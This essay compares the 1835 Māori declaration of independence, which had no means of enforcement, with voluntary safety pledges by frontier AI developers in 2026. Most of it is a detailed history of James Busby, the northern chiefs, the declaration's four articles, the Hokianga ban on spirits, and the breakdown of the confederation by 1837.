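# Declarations without an enforcer: the 1835 Māori declaration of independence and voluntary commitments by AI developers

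## The 1835 declaration, AI developers' pledges, and the question they raise

On 28 October 1835, 34 Māori chiefs from the far north of New Zealand signed a declaration of independence, He Whakaputanga o te Rangatiratanga o Nu Tireni, at Waitangi in the Bay of Islands. They signed in the name of a confederation, Te Whakaminenga (the United Tribes of New Zealand), which had no army, police or courts of its own. The British government acknowledged the declaration in 1836. Less than four years later, it sent an envoy to ask the chiefs to cede sovereignty.

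Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have also been signing joint pledges that no one can enforce. The companies promise to take certain precautions with their own products. The latest two pledges date from September and December 2026.

Although the two cases look very different, in both, several independent parties put their names to one public text, and no higher authority could make them keep it. What can such a declaration achieve, and does the 1835 case, whose outcome is known, help answer that question?

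### Northern New Zealand in the early 1830s

In 1835 only a few hundred Europeans lived north of present-day Auckland, most of them around the Bay of Islands and Hokianga, a harbour on the opposite coast. The Māori population of the same districts was well over 12,000. These figures come from *He Whakaputanga me te Tiriti / The Declaration and the Treaty* (2014), a report by the Waitangi Tribunal, the New Zealand commission of inquiry that hears Māori claims against the Crown. Power was still largely in Māori hands, and most settlers lived and traded under the protection of a local chief.

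The main Māori political unit was the hapū, a group of related families that usually took its name from a common ancestor and held land, fishing grounds and large canoes together. Related hapū form an iwi, which people now translate as "tribe", but three scholars whose work the Tribunal used, Manuka Henare, Hazel Petrie and Adrienne Puckey, think that iwi had no real political functions before about the 1850s. The Bay of Islands had a northern and a southern alliance of hapū, on uneasy terms with each other, and the Tribunal describes both as loose coalitions of autonomous groups. Nuki Aldridge, one of the claimants, said the rule was that "one hapu would not tell another hapu what to do".

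A rangatira was a chief. The Tribunal gives the word's meaning as "weaver of people", which fitted the work of organising planting and building, settling quarrels, making alliances and leading in war. Descent helped a person become a rangatira, but they kept the role through success and the consent of their followers. Another claimant, Pita Tipene, told the Tribunal that a rangatira who did not listen to the hapū would be "cast aside". A chief who signed in 1835 could therefore commit the hapū only as far as the hapū agreed.

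Three more Māori words recur. Mana is the authority and standing of a person or group, and it is bound up with their land. Māori Marsden, a theologian from Ngāpuhi (the collective name for the northern hapū), described it as permission that the gods delegate and humans only channel. A chief's mana could grow or shrink with their record in war, diplomacy and hospitality. Rangatiratanga is a chief's authority, the quality of being a rangatira, and the chiefs used this word for independence in 1835. Kāwanatanga, a newer word built on the English "governor", means governorship or government. Keane, in *He Whakaputanga*, an encyclopedia entry on the declaration, points out that the Māori text of the 1840 treaty used kāwanatanga where the English used "sovereignty", a choice with long consequences.

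Northern Māori had law but no central power to enforce it, so the injured party did. Among close kin the usual remedy was a taua muru, a group that visited the offenders and carried off or destroyed their property. Between unrelated groups an offence was more likely to end in war. Edward Durie, a judge who once chaired the Tribunal, argued that these norms counted as law because a breach brought a predictable response, and that it made no difference whether an outside authority or the parties themselves supplied it.

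British subjects fitted badly into this arrangement. Trade grew fast in the 1830s. Timber overtook flax as the main export, cash began to replace barter, and muskets remained the chief import until the middle of the decade. Trading ships also brought runaway sailors, escaped convicts and rum. Kororāreka, the main port, was known as the "hell-hole of the Pacific", according to NZHistory, the New Zealand government's history website. Because Māori sought redress from an offender's whole group, officials in Sydney feared that one captain's crime might get uninvolved settlers killed.

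In October 1831 thirteen chiefs met at Kerikeri and, with missionary help, wrote to King William IV. They had heard that the French were coming to take their land, and they asked him to be their "friend and guardian". They also asked him to be angry with those of his people who behaved badly in New Zealand, "lest the anger of the people of this land fall upon them".

### A Resident without force

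Lord Goderich, the minister for the colonies, had decided before the petition could reach him to respond to the disorder by posting a British Resident, an official representative who would live among the chiefs. Britain had long used Residents in India, where they dealt with British subjects indirectly, by persuading local rulers to act. Residents were also cheap, and a sceptical essay on the declaration in the NZ Herald calls residencies "an inexpensive alternative to annexation".

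The post went to James Busby, a Scottish settler in New South Wales who had no legal training and had never been to New Zealand. The historian Claudia Orange (1990) explains in *Busby, James* why he had little power. He could not command troops because he was a civilian, and the government refused to station a warship in New Zealand. He could not be a magistrate there because the country was independent, so he could not arrest anyone or take sworn testimony. He could only mediate, and Māori called him a "Man-o-war without guns", according to NZHistory's *The British Resident*.

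Before Busby sailed, the governor's council in Sydney had warned that a Resident without soldiers would achieve nothing. Goderich hoped to fix part of the problem with a bill allowing New South Wales to punish crimes by British subjects in the Pacific islands, but it failed after members of Parliament objected that they could not legislate for a foreign country. The Waitangi Tribunal explains that under the existing law, Busby could send witnesses to Sydney to obtain an arrest warrant, wait for it to come back, and then find a way to catch the offender and ship him across the Tasman Sea for trial. When about 600 Māori gathered to receive Busby on 17 May 1833, one chief told him that he would have done better to bring soldiers.

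Busby could try to use the chiefs' authority. Sir Richard Bourke, the governor of New South Wales, had suggested that he lead them towards "a settled form of government" with courts that could try offenders of any nation. Busby took this up enthusiastically. He planned a national congress of rangatira and resolved to deal with them on international matters "in their collective capacity only". He expected the congress to follow his advice, which would give him and Britain "almost entire authority" over the north.

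An attack on Busby's house tested the idea before the declaration. On the night of 30 April 1834 robbers broke into his storeroom and shot at him, and a splinter from the door frame hit him in the face. Six months later a local chief, Rete, confessed before his fellow chiefs. Fourteen leading rangatira agreed that Rete should forfeit his land and leave the district. In March 1835 a meeting of twenty confirmed the sentence, and a party of twelve went with Busby to carry it out. Rete's relations burned his huts. The chiefs present signed a deed giving the land, about 130 acres, to the British king.

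By May, Rete was back, using some fishing huts within a quarter of a mile of Busby's house, and the chiefs did nothing to remove him. Busby saw no point in calling them together again. He thought they had agreed "under the impression that a Ship of War was watching their proceedings". HMS *Hyacinth* had been in the bay because Busby had asked its captain to stay until the meeting was over. Blankets had also helped persuade the chiefs, who first wanted to send only four men to Rete's village. The number rose to twelve when word spread that Busby was handing out blankets.

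This suggests, but does not prove, that joint decisions held only while a warship was in sight. Most of the evidence comes from Busby, who was asking his superiors for more power at the time and had reason to emphasise what the chiefs could not do. The chiefs may have judged that driving Rete out would make the quarrel worse, which is how the Tribunal interprets it. Busby himself had remarked that Māori would find it strange to punish a crime that had not injured them or their kin. Nobody attacked Busby again. Still, the chiefs carried out only the part of the sentence that took one day and did not enforce the part that needed continuing effort.

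A second trial came from Hokianga, where on 21 September 1835 the leading chiefs, missionaries and traders banned the import of spirits and named a board of one chief and two traders to search ships. Some barrels of rum went into the harbour, but some settlers resisted, and the ban does not appear to have lasted long in practice. Busby disliked it from the start because he thought that only all the chiefs together should make law. Five weeks later, after the Anglo-French adventurer Charles de Thierry announced that he was coming to set up a sovereign state in Hokianga, Busby called the meeting at Waitangi that produced the declaration.

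### What AI developers are, and what they promise

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A single model can handle writing, programming, research and much else.

A commitment by such a company is voluntary when no law requires it and the commitment itself sets no penalty for breaking it. A company that breaks a public promise may still lose customers or staff, or provoke legislators into writing the promise into law, but those consequences depend on what other people decide to do afterwards. The signatories have not agreed to a fine, a court or an inspector with the right to stop them.

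A typical example is the accord that President Donald Trump published on 29 September 2026, when he received the heads of major AI companies. Six firms had signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, describe its contents as voluntary commitments, including internal controls and independent audits. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord leaves the United States with a self-regulatory framework. The headline's "morally binding" is about as strong a description as such a text allows. In December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies are to hire outside auditors by the 31st. The White House has been weighing whether to turn the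 accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The convenor of such a text brings the parties together and usually also drafts it. Busby was the convenor in 1835, and his agenda differed from that of the chiefs. The White House was the convenor in September 2026. Two parties shared the role for the ten Dumfries House Principles of December 2026. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that King Charles III invited the companies to Scotland and that the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, wrote the text. A convenor can call a meeting and publish a list of names, but it can do more only if it holds other powers. A president has far more of these than Busby had as a Resident without guns.

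### Two ways for an unenforced text to fail

Signatories may break a declaration or pledge, for example by failing to meet or hire auditors as promised (failure by signatories). Someone who never signed may also ignore it, even if the signatories keep it faithfully (failure by outsiders).

People often use the phrase "it had no force" both when a signatory breaks a declaration and when an outsider ignores it, but the two problems need different remedies. If the chiefs had met at Waitangi every autumn, as they had undertaken to do, and made laws that every hapū obeyed, a British government determined to annex the country could still have sent ships. Similarly, if all six companies keep every line of the September accord, a seventh developer, bound by no commitment, could still release a dangerous model. Better monitoring of the signatories would help in neither case. The signatories would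 need power over the outsider, or the outsider would need a reason to treat the text as valid. When a signatory defects, recognition from abroad is of little use, and the other signatories need a way to notice the breach and impose consequences for it.

The record from 1835 contains something of both. Keane writes that the signatories' promised congress did not meet, at a time when several intertribal wars were under way. But NZHistory's *He Whakaputanga o te Rangatiratanga o Nu Tirene* adds that, according to Ngāpuhi histories, Te Whakaminenga had been meeting before 1835 and continued to meet afterwards, even during wars. Among the outsiders, the Colonial Office, the London department in charge of colonial policy, gave a mixed response. One official called the document "silly and unauthorised", but the minister, Lord Glenelg, acknowledged it in the king's name and offered protection so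 far as British interests allowed. The usual short account, that the Colonial Office disregarded the declaration, is therefore only partly true. Orange counts the acknowledged declaration among the reasons why Britain sought a treaty of cession in 1840.

The two cases also differ in that the chiefs were asserting authority, while AI developers are promising to limit or check their own actions. According to the Tribunal's summary, carried in Scoop's *Report on Stage 1 of the Te Paparahi o Te Raki Inquiry*, the chiefs declared that only they could make law within their territories. An assertion of authority is addressed largely to outsiders and succeeds when they accept it, whereas a promise of restraint succeeds when the people who made it keep it. The declaration therefore probably depended most on the British government, and the AI pledges probably depend most on the companies that signed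 them. The distinction is not absolute, since the chiefs also made promises to each other, and a company's restraint may not last if rivals that signed nothing take its customers.

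## Who wrote and signed the 1835 declaration, and what it said

The declaration had two forerunners, the petition to William IV in 1831 and the choice of a national flag in 1834. In both cases northern chiefs dealt with Britain as a group, and a Briton living in New Zealand helped arrange it.

### The petition and the flag

The petition began with a rumour in Sydney that the captain of a French warship, *La Favorite*, meant to seize New Zealand. Rewa, a Bay of Islands chief, and the missionary William Yate were in Sydney when the ship arrived in September 1831, and they brought the rumour home. Northern Māori had killed the French explorer Marion du Fresne in 1772 and may still have feared revenge, since the petition calls the French "the tribe of Marion". *La Favorite* anchored in the Bay on 4 October, a day before the date on the petition. The missionaries soon saw that the French had come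 in peace, but they let the petition go to London unchanged.

Historians disagree about who was responsible for the letter. Peter Adams held the missionaries almost entirely responsible. Grant Phillipson, who gave evidence to the Waitangi Tribunal, thought the thirteen signers, eight from the Bay of Islands and five from Hokianga, were too powerful and independent for missionaries to have directed them. The Tribunal preferred Phillipson's view that Māori and missionaries had produced the letter together. The letter opens with "ko matou ko nga Rangatira", "we, the chiefs", and the declaration begins almost the same way. Nuki Aldridge, the claimant who described the independence of hapū, took this "we" as a sign of missionary drafting, because by custom nobody could speak for other people's hapū.

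The flag dealt with a commercial problem. A shipyard at Horeke in Hokianga was building vessels for the Sydney trade, but British law denied registration to ships from places that were not part of a recognised state. In November 1830 customs officers in Sydney seized the *Sir George Murray*, a 400-ton ship from Horeke, with two leading Hokianga chiefs, Patuone and Te Taonui, on board. Orange calls the seizure an insult to the chiefs' mana.

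Days before he formally met the chiefs in 1833, Busby was planning to certify New Zealand-built ships, on condition that two-thirds of the chiefs agreed on a flag and asked the King to respect it. He saw this as a chance to make the chiefs act together, and as a first step towards his congress. The first design Governor Bourke sent from Sydney lacked red, a colour Māori associated with rank, and the missionaries turned it down. HMS *Alligator* brought three more, and on 20 March 1834 Busby gathered about 25 chiefs at Waitangi to choose one.

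He allowed no discussion. A mission assistant called the chiefs by name across a rope into a separate part of the tent, so that only the men Busby had picked could vote. Busby reported 12 votes for the winning flag, 10 for the second and 3 for the third. The *Alligator*'s surgeon, William Marshall, counted 12, 10 and 6, and saw two chiefs abstain because they suspected a trick. An Austrian visitor, Baron Karl von Huegel, wrote that most of the voters did not care which flag won until the clerk pressed each of them for a preference. The chiefs debated afterwards, while Busby gave the Europeans a meal in his house.

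After the vote, the ship's crew fired a 21-gun salute. The King approved the flag, and the Royal Navy received orders to respect it. Busby later described the King's approval as an acknowledgement of the sovereignty of the chiefs "in their collective capacity", a phrase he also used in the declaration.

### De Thierry's letter and the meeting at Waitangi

Charles de Thierry had French parents and had spent most of his life in England. In 1820 he met two visiting chiefs at Cambridge, the northern war leader Hongi Hika and the younger Waikato. Two years later the missionary Thomas Kendall signed a deed on de Thierry's behalf with three Hokianga chiefs, Patuone, Nene and Muriwai, for some 40,000 acres in exchange for 36 axes. By 1825, after being imprisoned for bankruptcy, de Thierry was claiming to have bought sovereignty along with the land. He crossed the Pacific in 1835, stopping in the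 Marquesas to declare himself king of an island, and wrote from Tahiti that he was on his way with armed troops to found "a Sovereign Government". He told the missionaries that he had already "declared the Independence of New Zealand", meaning independence under his own rule.

Busby thought de Thierry was probably a "madman", but feared that he might ally himself with one group of hapū and unsettle the rest. He wrote to Bourke that he would call the chiefs together to declare their country independent and to assert, as a collective body, their exclusive right to its sovereignty. He also sent out 70 printed invitations, in which he asked whether the land should go to this stranger "and all you be slaves, or not". Busby had therefore settled the substance of the declaration two and a half weeks before the chiefs met.

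About 35 chiefs came to Busby's house on 28 October. Floods apparently kept several Hokianga leaders away. None of the three men named on de Thierry's deed was there. Busby gave each chief a blanket, served pork, and again had trouble separating the leading men from their followers. De Thierry had written that Hongi and other chiefs had invited him to New Zealand, but Waikato "indignantly denied" inviting him. The chiefs agreed unanimously not to let de Thierry land. Busby and the missionaries then spent "a considerable time" explaining the declaration, which the chiefs also agreed to.

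These details come from Busby, who wrote the only known first-hand accounts of the meeting. Other evidence confirms that people took de Thierry seriously. When HMS *Beagle* sailed into the Bay at the end of the year, residents mistook it for his ship, and only one boat went out, reluctantly, to look. The *Beagle*'s captain, Robert FitzRoy, thought de Thierry would hardly have escaped with his life if he had come.

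### Who drafted, translated and signed it

Busby drafted the declaration in English. Henry Williams, a missionary of the Church Missionary Society, translated it into Māori, and Eruera Pare Hongi, a young relative of Hongi Hika, wrote out the copy that the chiefs signed. NZHistory and Archives New Zealand's online guide to the document, *He Whakaputanga o te Rangatiratanga o Nu Tireni*, both give this division of labour. Pare appears on the signed sheet as "te kai tuhituhi", the scribe.

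How much Pare and the chiefs shaped the wording is less certain. Phil Parkinson, a specialist in archival documents, argued that Pare merely copied Williams's translation, so that a British initiative would look like a Māori one. Patu Hohepa, a linguist and former Māori Language Commissioner, thought the text resembled formal Ngāpuhi speech and credited Pare with it. Margaret Mutu, a professor of Māori studies, found the Māori awkward and attributed this to Williams's limits as a translator. Since experts read the four short paragraphs so differently, style alone is unlikely to settle the question.

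A draft in Williams's handwriting is better evidence. It nearly matches the signed text, and Pare's copy includes the corrections made on it. One correction adds "o nga hapu", "of the hapū", to the name of the confederation. The scholar Manuka Henare believed that this change resulted from the debate on 28 October and that it protected the standing of each hapū. That is possible, but Williams could also have made the change before the debate.

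Busby gave conflicting accounts of who wrote the declaration. Three days after the meeting, he told Bourke that he had drawn it up for the chiefs. Yet on the English copy for the King, he certified that it followed "the translation of Missionaries", which implied that the Māori text came first. In 1837 he wrote of the chiefs' appeal to the King in article 4 that "the sentiment and the language were their own". However, Williams's draft already contains that article. By 1837 Busby was also pressing for a British protectorate, so it helped him to present the appeal as the chiefs' own idea.

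The Tribunal concluded that the signed text was most likely a missionary translation of Busby's English, copied out by Pare. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the ideas were new to the chiefs. Aldridge noted that the confederation's name is underlined in the original and took this to mean that the confederation already existed. The underlining is slight evidence by itself, but according to NZHistory, Ngāpuhi generally hold that the declaration grew out of the confederation's existing meetings.

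Thirty-four chiefs signed on the day. Some wrote their names, and others made a mark or drew their moko (facial tattoo pattern). Busby's English copy refers to "thirty-five Hereditary chiefs or Heads of tribes". The scribe, Pare, is the last name on the signed sheet, so Busby may have counted him, but that is a guess. By 22 July 1839, another 18 names had been added beneath a codicil for chiefs who had missed the meeting, bringing the total to 52. Nene probably signed the day after the meeting. Te Hāpuku, from Hawke's Bay, far to the south, signed in 1838. The last name added was Te Wherowhero, the Waikato leader who later became the first Māori king, and a scribe signed for him.

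The printed versions have a different list of signers again. Archives New Zealand records that the missionary printer William Colenso made 60 copies in 1836 and another 100 in April 1837. They include only the first six later signers and omit three original ones. One of the three was Waikato, whose party had killed two people at a meeting at Busby's house in January 1836.

Busby told the King that the signers fairly represented the tribes from the North Cape to the latitude of the River Thames. This was an exaggeration in 1835, because nearly all of them came from the Bay of Islands and Hokianga. But they included leaders of both rival Bay alliances, which Orange considers "no mean achievement". Few Hokianga chiefs signed at first. Of the five leading chiefs who had backed the ban on spirits there in September, only Moetara was among the first 34 signers, and the other four signed later.

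### The four articles in English and Māori

Busby sent only the English text to Sydney and London, so officials there judged a document that no chief had signed. The English and Māori versions follow the same order, but several key words do not match. The table uses modern Māori spelling, which has "wh" where the 1835 text has "w".

| Article | Kind of statement | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|---|
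| 1 | Assertion of authority | "Independence"; "Independent State"; "United Tribes" | rangatiratanga; whenua rangatira (chiefly land); Te Whakaminenga o ngā Hapū (the gathering of hapū) |
| 2 | Assertion of authority | "sovereign power and authority"; "in their collective capacity"; "in Congress assembled" | kīngitanga (kingship) and mana; i tō mātou huihuinga (in our gathering) |
| 3 | Promise to meet yearly and make laws; invitation to the southern tribes | "meet in Congress"; "laws" | huihui ki te rūnanga (gather in council); ture (laws) |
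| 4 | Thanks to the King; request for protection | "parent"; "Protector" | matua (parent) |

In the English text of article 1, the chiefs create an "Independent State" under a single name. In the Māori text, they declare their rangatiratanga over the land and call it whenua rangatira. Henare's translation, which NZHistory prints beside Busby's English, renders this phrase as "chiefly country", while the historian Samuel Carpenter suggests "a Free Country". Aldridge understood it as a land at peace, which other people could enter safely. None of these readings requires a single state; a chiefly country, for example, can have many chiefs.

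Williams used two terms for "sovereign power and authority" in article 2, kīngitanga and mana i te whenua. Kīngitanga is built on the English word "king", and some of the signers knew something about kings. Waikato had met George IV, and Kawiti, a leader of the southern alliance, had complained of his treatment in Sydney in 1811 by saying "I was a King in New Zealand". Mana i te whenua means the mana that comes from the land. Carpenter thinks Williams paired the terms deliberately to convey the English idea of sovereignty. Henare objected that the English describes only the effects of mana, which are power and authority, and leaves out its source. A chief could hardly hand over mana that came from the hapū's own land and ancestors, whereas a ruler can transfer sovereignty to an assembly or sign it away.

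The texts also differ about who holds this power. In the English, it belongs to the chiefs "in their collective capacity", and they refuse to permit any separate lawmaking authority. Read literally, that would stop a single chief from making law at home. The Māori text has only "i tō mātou huihuinga", "in our gathering". Huihuinga is an everyday word for a meeting, and it is also used for "Congress" at the end of the article. Most of the claimants before the Tribunal took the gathering to mean the chiefs who had met at Busby's house, each keeping their existing authority. Aldridge added that "hunga ke", the "other people" whom the article bars from making laws, meant foreigners and not other Māori.

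Article 2 also allows the chiefs to appoint people to exercise kāwanatanga, the Māori for "function of government", under laws the chiefs have made. In Māori Bible translations of the 1830s, this word described the rule of Roman governors, who ranked below kings. The anthropologist Anne Salmond concludes that the chiefs could delegate kāwanatanga and still keep their mana and kīngitanga.

In Article 3, the signers promised each other that they would meet at Waitangi every autumn to make laws for justice, peace, good order and fair trade. The Māori text uses rūnanga, a formal council, for this meeting, which is closer to "Congress" than huihuinga is. Northern Māori already held large gatherings of several hapū in autumn, after the kūmara (sweet potato) harvest. The article sets no voting rule or penalty and does not specify to whom the laws would apply. The Tribunal inferred that the chiefs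 had dealings with Europeans in mind, because the aims match their earlier complaints to the King and because tikanga (custom) already governed relations among Māori.

The same article invites the southern tribes to stop fighting and join. They had reason to be wary, since Tītore, one of the signers, had returned only in 1833 from a raid on Tauranga, well to the south. Aldridge read the invitation as an assurance that the southern tribes no longer needed to fear Ngāpuhi.

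In article 4 the chiefs thank the King for recognising their flag and ask for his protection in return for their care of his subjects. In the English text, they ask him both to "continue to be the parent of their infant State" and to become its protector against attempts on its independence. In the Māori text, they ask him only to be a matua (parent) during their "childhood", to prevent anyone from denying their rangatiratanga. The English text could therefore support a general guardianship over New Zealand, which the Māori text does not offer. Within three months Busby was citing this appeal in letters asking Bourke for a British protectorate.

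### What Busby and the chiefs wanted

In his dispatch to Bourke of 31 October, Busby wrote that he had "little doubt" that the chiefs could be led to pass whatever laws the British government thought best, provided a military force helped carry them out. He expected an independent New Zealand under British protection to be a dependency of the empire "in everything but the name". He opposed taking the country at the expense of Māori rights and did not consider his plan a fraud on them. He described it as "protecting a Nation in its minority". He privately called the declaration the "Magna Charta of New Zealand Independence".

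Busby also had a rival in Thomas McDonnell, a Hokianga trader who had become Additional British Resident in July 1834, partly by telling officials that Busby was ineffectual. McDonnell was supposed to consult Busby but often did not, and he chaired the September meeting that adopted the Hokianga ban on spirits, which Busby disliked.

The historian John Ross argued in 1980 that article 2 had nothing to do with de Thierry and was a weapon in "a ridiculous vendetta with McDonnell". His argument has some merit. Taken literally, the English text ruled out the Hokianga ban, and Busby soon called enforcement of the ban a breach of the declaration and told McDonnell not to enforce it. But de Thierry had proclaimed himself a sovereign, which made him an obvious target for an article reserving sovereignty to the chiefs. Don Loveridge, another historian who gave evidence to the Tribunal, offers a better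 explanation. De Thierry's letter gave Busby an opportunity to carry out a plan he had held for at least two years, which would also stop local lawmaking before it became established. The Tribunal found this convincing.

The chiefs' motives are harder to establish. No detailed record of their speeches survives, and much of the Māori evidence comes from descendants who spoke to the Tribunal more than 170 years later. Their accounts agree that the chiefs wanted to keep authority over their own lands and to strengthen a friendship with the British Crown that, in the chiefs' eyes, went back to Hongi's meeting with George IV in 1820. The chiefs also valued the trade that came with that friendship. This fits the Māori text and what the chiefs had done before 1835. NZHistory likewise contrasts Busby's hope of making New Zealand a British possession with the chiefs' wish to assert their authority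 to the wider world.

Historians disagree about whether the chiefs also wanted a national government. Henare saw the declaration as one of a series of deliberate steps by which a Māori nation emerged. Phillipson thought the chiefs cared less about the proposed congress than about the alliance, and may have accepted the congress to please Busby or as a distant ideal. Busby reported that they doubted whether such a body could enforce its laws. The Tribunal largely agreed with Phillipson, reasoning that chiefs who intended to found a single state would have chosen their own occasion rather than waiting for a letter from Tahiti to prompt the British Resident.

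The Tribunal also thought it very unlikely that Busby had told the chiefs about his plan for a government backed by British troops. Nothing in the Māori text suggested it to them. By signing, the chiefs had refused to let foreigners make their laws. Three days later, Busby told Bourke that Britain could decide what those laws should be.

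## How the confederation decided, and why it could not compel its members

The chiefs at Waitangi saw the weakness of a congress before anyone had tried to hold one. In a draft letter of October 1836 to his patron, the Earl of Haddington, Busby recalled, and agreed with, an objection they had raised a year earlier. If eleven chiefs kept a law and the twelfth broke it, the eleven could only let the crime go unpunished or "levy war Tribe against Tribe as at present".

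By then Busby wanted British troops, so the objection suited him. But it also fits what other evidence there is of how northern chiefs made decisions. His later claim is harder to believe. In unpublished memoirs, Busby wrote that he had fully explained to the chiefs that each was giving up his power to the congress. The Waitangi Tribunal found no mention of this in the dispatches he wrote just after the meeting, and thought it inconceivable that the chiefs would have agreed to give up their power.

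### Decisions by consent

An assembly of chiefs had no fighters of its own, only those whom the hapū were willing to send. The linguist Patu Hohepa gave the Tribunal the example of Hongi Hika's war parties, in which the hapū had equal mana and any that disagreed with how Hongi ran them went home. Another witness, Bruce Gregory, compared the confederation to Switzerland in the same period. Its members had different laws, languages, weights and measures, but they agreed to resist invasion and keep trade moving through the Alps.

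Nuki Aldridge similarly described Te Whakaminenga as a body in which a hapū could raise a matter or approve a decision afterwards. The gatherings made laws this way about occupation, trade, peace and good order. The hapū also swore to protect each other from having their mana "trampled on", while each rangatira remained responsible for his own area. In the Tribunal's summary of his evidence, Te Whakaminenga could make laws with the consent of the hapū but could not override their authority. Under such a rule, a law does not apply to a hapū that rejects it, so rejecting the law does not breach it.

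Aldridge dated the first gathering to 1808, at Te Ngaere in Whangaroa, north of the Bay of Islands. Te Pahi, a Bay of Islands chief, had come back from Sydney convinced that the hapū could not survive more European settlement if they stayed separate. Ani Taniwha, another witness, also put the first meeting at about 1808, but thought the chiefs had met because Ngāti Whātua, a people to the south, had defeated Ngāpuhi at the battle of Moremonui the year before. In her account, they discussed Europeans only later.

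These are oral traditions, and the Tribunal noted that they were new to the historical record. But written sources describe something similar. In a 1973 thesis based mainly on missionary records, Angela Ballara studied the hahunga, a ceremony at which people cleaned and reburied the bones of their dead. Hahunga usually took place in autumn and brought together many hapū, who often used the occasion to plan a war or confirm a peace. The guests could make decisions only by consensus, and even then nobody could force a chief to comply. Leaders in the Bay of Islands and Hokianga apparently gave up hahunga after May 1835, mainly because the feasts cost too much. Five months later, many of the same leaders promised Busby that they would meet every autumn.

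The Tribunal accepted that chiefs had met regularly before 1835 and that one large meeting took place in 1808. It found no evidence of a single body with a stable membership, and suggested that later generations may have applied the name Te Whakaminenga to earlier meetings. This seems the best reading, since the northern and southern alliances were fighting each other for part of this period. Erima Henare, a witness from Ngāti Hine, said that chiefs in the 1820s had discussed uniting under one king but could not agree whether to choose Hongi, from the northern alliance, or the elder Pōmare, from the southern. When the missionary Samuel Marsden suggested that Hongi become king, Hongi refused, saying that all hapū were autonomous.

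### The Hokianga ban on spirits

The best-documented rule that northern chiefs made in these years is the Hokianga ban on spirits of September 1835. Henry Williams had asked Busby to support a similar ban in the Bay of Islands, which local chiefs would enforce. Busby refused. He believed the chiefs would happily pass such a law, but expected "riot and disorder" if they and their followers tried to enforce it against British subjects. Less than two weeks later, the Hokianga chiefs adopted their ban without him.

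Gray (2016), in *Whispers in a bottle*, says the missionary William White and the Additional Resident, McDonnell, led the campaign. The chiefs had their own reasons to support it. A descendant of Moetara, one of the five leading chiefs who backed the ban, told the Tribunal that Moetara had seen the pōrangi (madness) that came with alcohol and did not want it for his people. About 500 Māori and a few colonists attended the meeting at the Mangungu mission station, according to *Temperance and Prohibition in New Zealand*, a history that reprints the resolutions. McDonnell had already poured away his stock of spirits, and two other traders had decided to do the same.

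The resolutions were far more specific than the declaration that followed five weeks later:

- Moetara and two Europeans, Captain Young and Mr Oakes, would board every ship that entered the river and tell its master about the "native law".
- If anyone tried to land spirits, both the spirits and the boat carrying them were liable to seizure.
- A sale carried a fine of £50, half from the seller and half from the buyer.
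- A committee of four men, all with English names, would decide any matters arising from the meeting.

The ban therefore had inspectors, a penalty and a body to settle disputes, all of which the declaration lacked. At first the ban worked. A party went out to a ship loading timber for Australia and demanded the spirits on board. The master saw that he had no alternative and had a large cask of rum brought on deck, complaining that his crew would have to sail without their grog. The Māori in the party rolled the cask to the gangway, emptied it into the sea and handed it back to him.

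Settlers on shore were harder to control. Some went back to drinking openly, and a few danced around the mission chapel with bottles of rum. The resolutions named people to search ships, but no one to collect fines from settlers. A visiting ship's master was also easier to pressure, because he was outnumbered and needed the chiefs' goodwill to load his timber. Settlers depended on the chiefs too, but the chiefs profited from their trade and may not have wanted to drive them away for drinking.

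The ban also divided the British officials. Busby held that only all the chiefs together could make law, but McDonnell told Governor Bourke that it was hopeless to try to gather them all in one place. Bourke and his council sided with McDonnell and approved the ban, provided that Māori enacted and enforced it themselves "under the Native Law". It is unclear from the surviving accounts whether the ban ended more because Busby ordered McDonnell not to enforce it or because settlers defied it. The chiefs had made a rule for one harbour within a day and enforced it against at least one ship, while there is no record of any law made by the confederation, which claimed authority over the whole north.

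### The congress that was due each autumn

Under article 3, a yearly congress was to make laws. The signers did not mention courts, although Busby hoped for them. The congress was due to meet for the first time at Waitangi between March and May 1836.

Busby was in no hurry to hold the congress. Soon after the signing, he told Bourke that the declaration had only laid a "foundation" for a legislature and a government, and had come earlier than he had intended. He recommended that Māori make no more laws for the time being. Robert FitzRoy, the captain of the *Beagle*, spent nine days in the Bay at the end of 1835 and noticed that nobody had organised an executive. He thought some chiefs were hesitating to use even their old authority at home because they were unsure what they had agreed to. The chiefs' behaviour over the next two years does not support this impression.

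The killings at Busby's house on 12 January 1836 made a congress there much less likely. Waikato, one of the signers, had allowed two European traders to cut kauri trees at Whananaki, on the coast south of the Bay. Noa, a chief of Ngāti Manu, said the land belonged to his people. Busby agreed to mediate. Noa brought about 150 men, women and children, most of them unarmed, while Waikato came with 35 to 40 men who had hidden guns nearby. As Noa's side set out its ancestral claim, a scuffle broke out, and Waikato's men fetched the guns and killed two of Noa's people.

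Four of the chiefs in Noa's party were on Busby's list of heads of tribes. They told him they had come because they considered his house sacred, and that "they would assemble there no more". They agreed to hold off on revenge while he asked Britain to act, which suggests he still had some influence. But he had lost the place where the congress was supposed to meet.

The killings were also a real case of the twelfth chief. Busby wrote to Bourke that the duties of the confederated chiefs "exist as yet only in theory". Bourke refused to send troops and suggested that the chiefs banish Waikato and confiscate his property, as they had done with Rete. Busby answered that this would start a general war. Tītore, the northern leader, had offered to support Waikato in any fighting, and the younger Pōmare, a southern leader, would support Noa. Both had signed the declaration.

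Kinship made this problem general, because an attack on one person could oblige relatives all over the north to respond. Busby remarked in 1837 that few people were too insignificant to start a war. Any attempt to punish one chief was likely to split the confederation, since he had relatives and allies among the others. In their own example, the chiefs had assumed that eleven would stand together against one.

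### The war of 1837

In April 1837, when the second yearly congress was due, the northern and southern alliances went to war in the Bay of Islands. By Busby's count, the northern side, under Tītore, had about 800 fighters and Pōmare had about 200. Pōmare had accused northern chiefs of murdering a female relative who had disappeared, but she had left on a ship for Cloudy Bay, in the South Island. Some historians think he also wanted to retake the port of Kororāreka, which the southern alliance had given up after a war in 1830. Some of the claimants traced the quarrel to the killing of a southern chief in 1828.

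The fighting lasted until about June and killed at most 30 to 50 Māori. One of the dead was Pi, a Te Māhurehure chief who had signed the declaration. According to Ngāti Hine tradition, Kawiti, who had also signed it, killed him.

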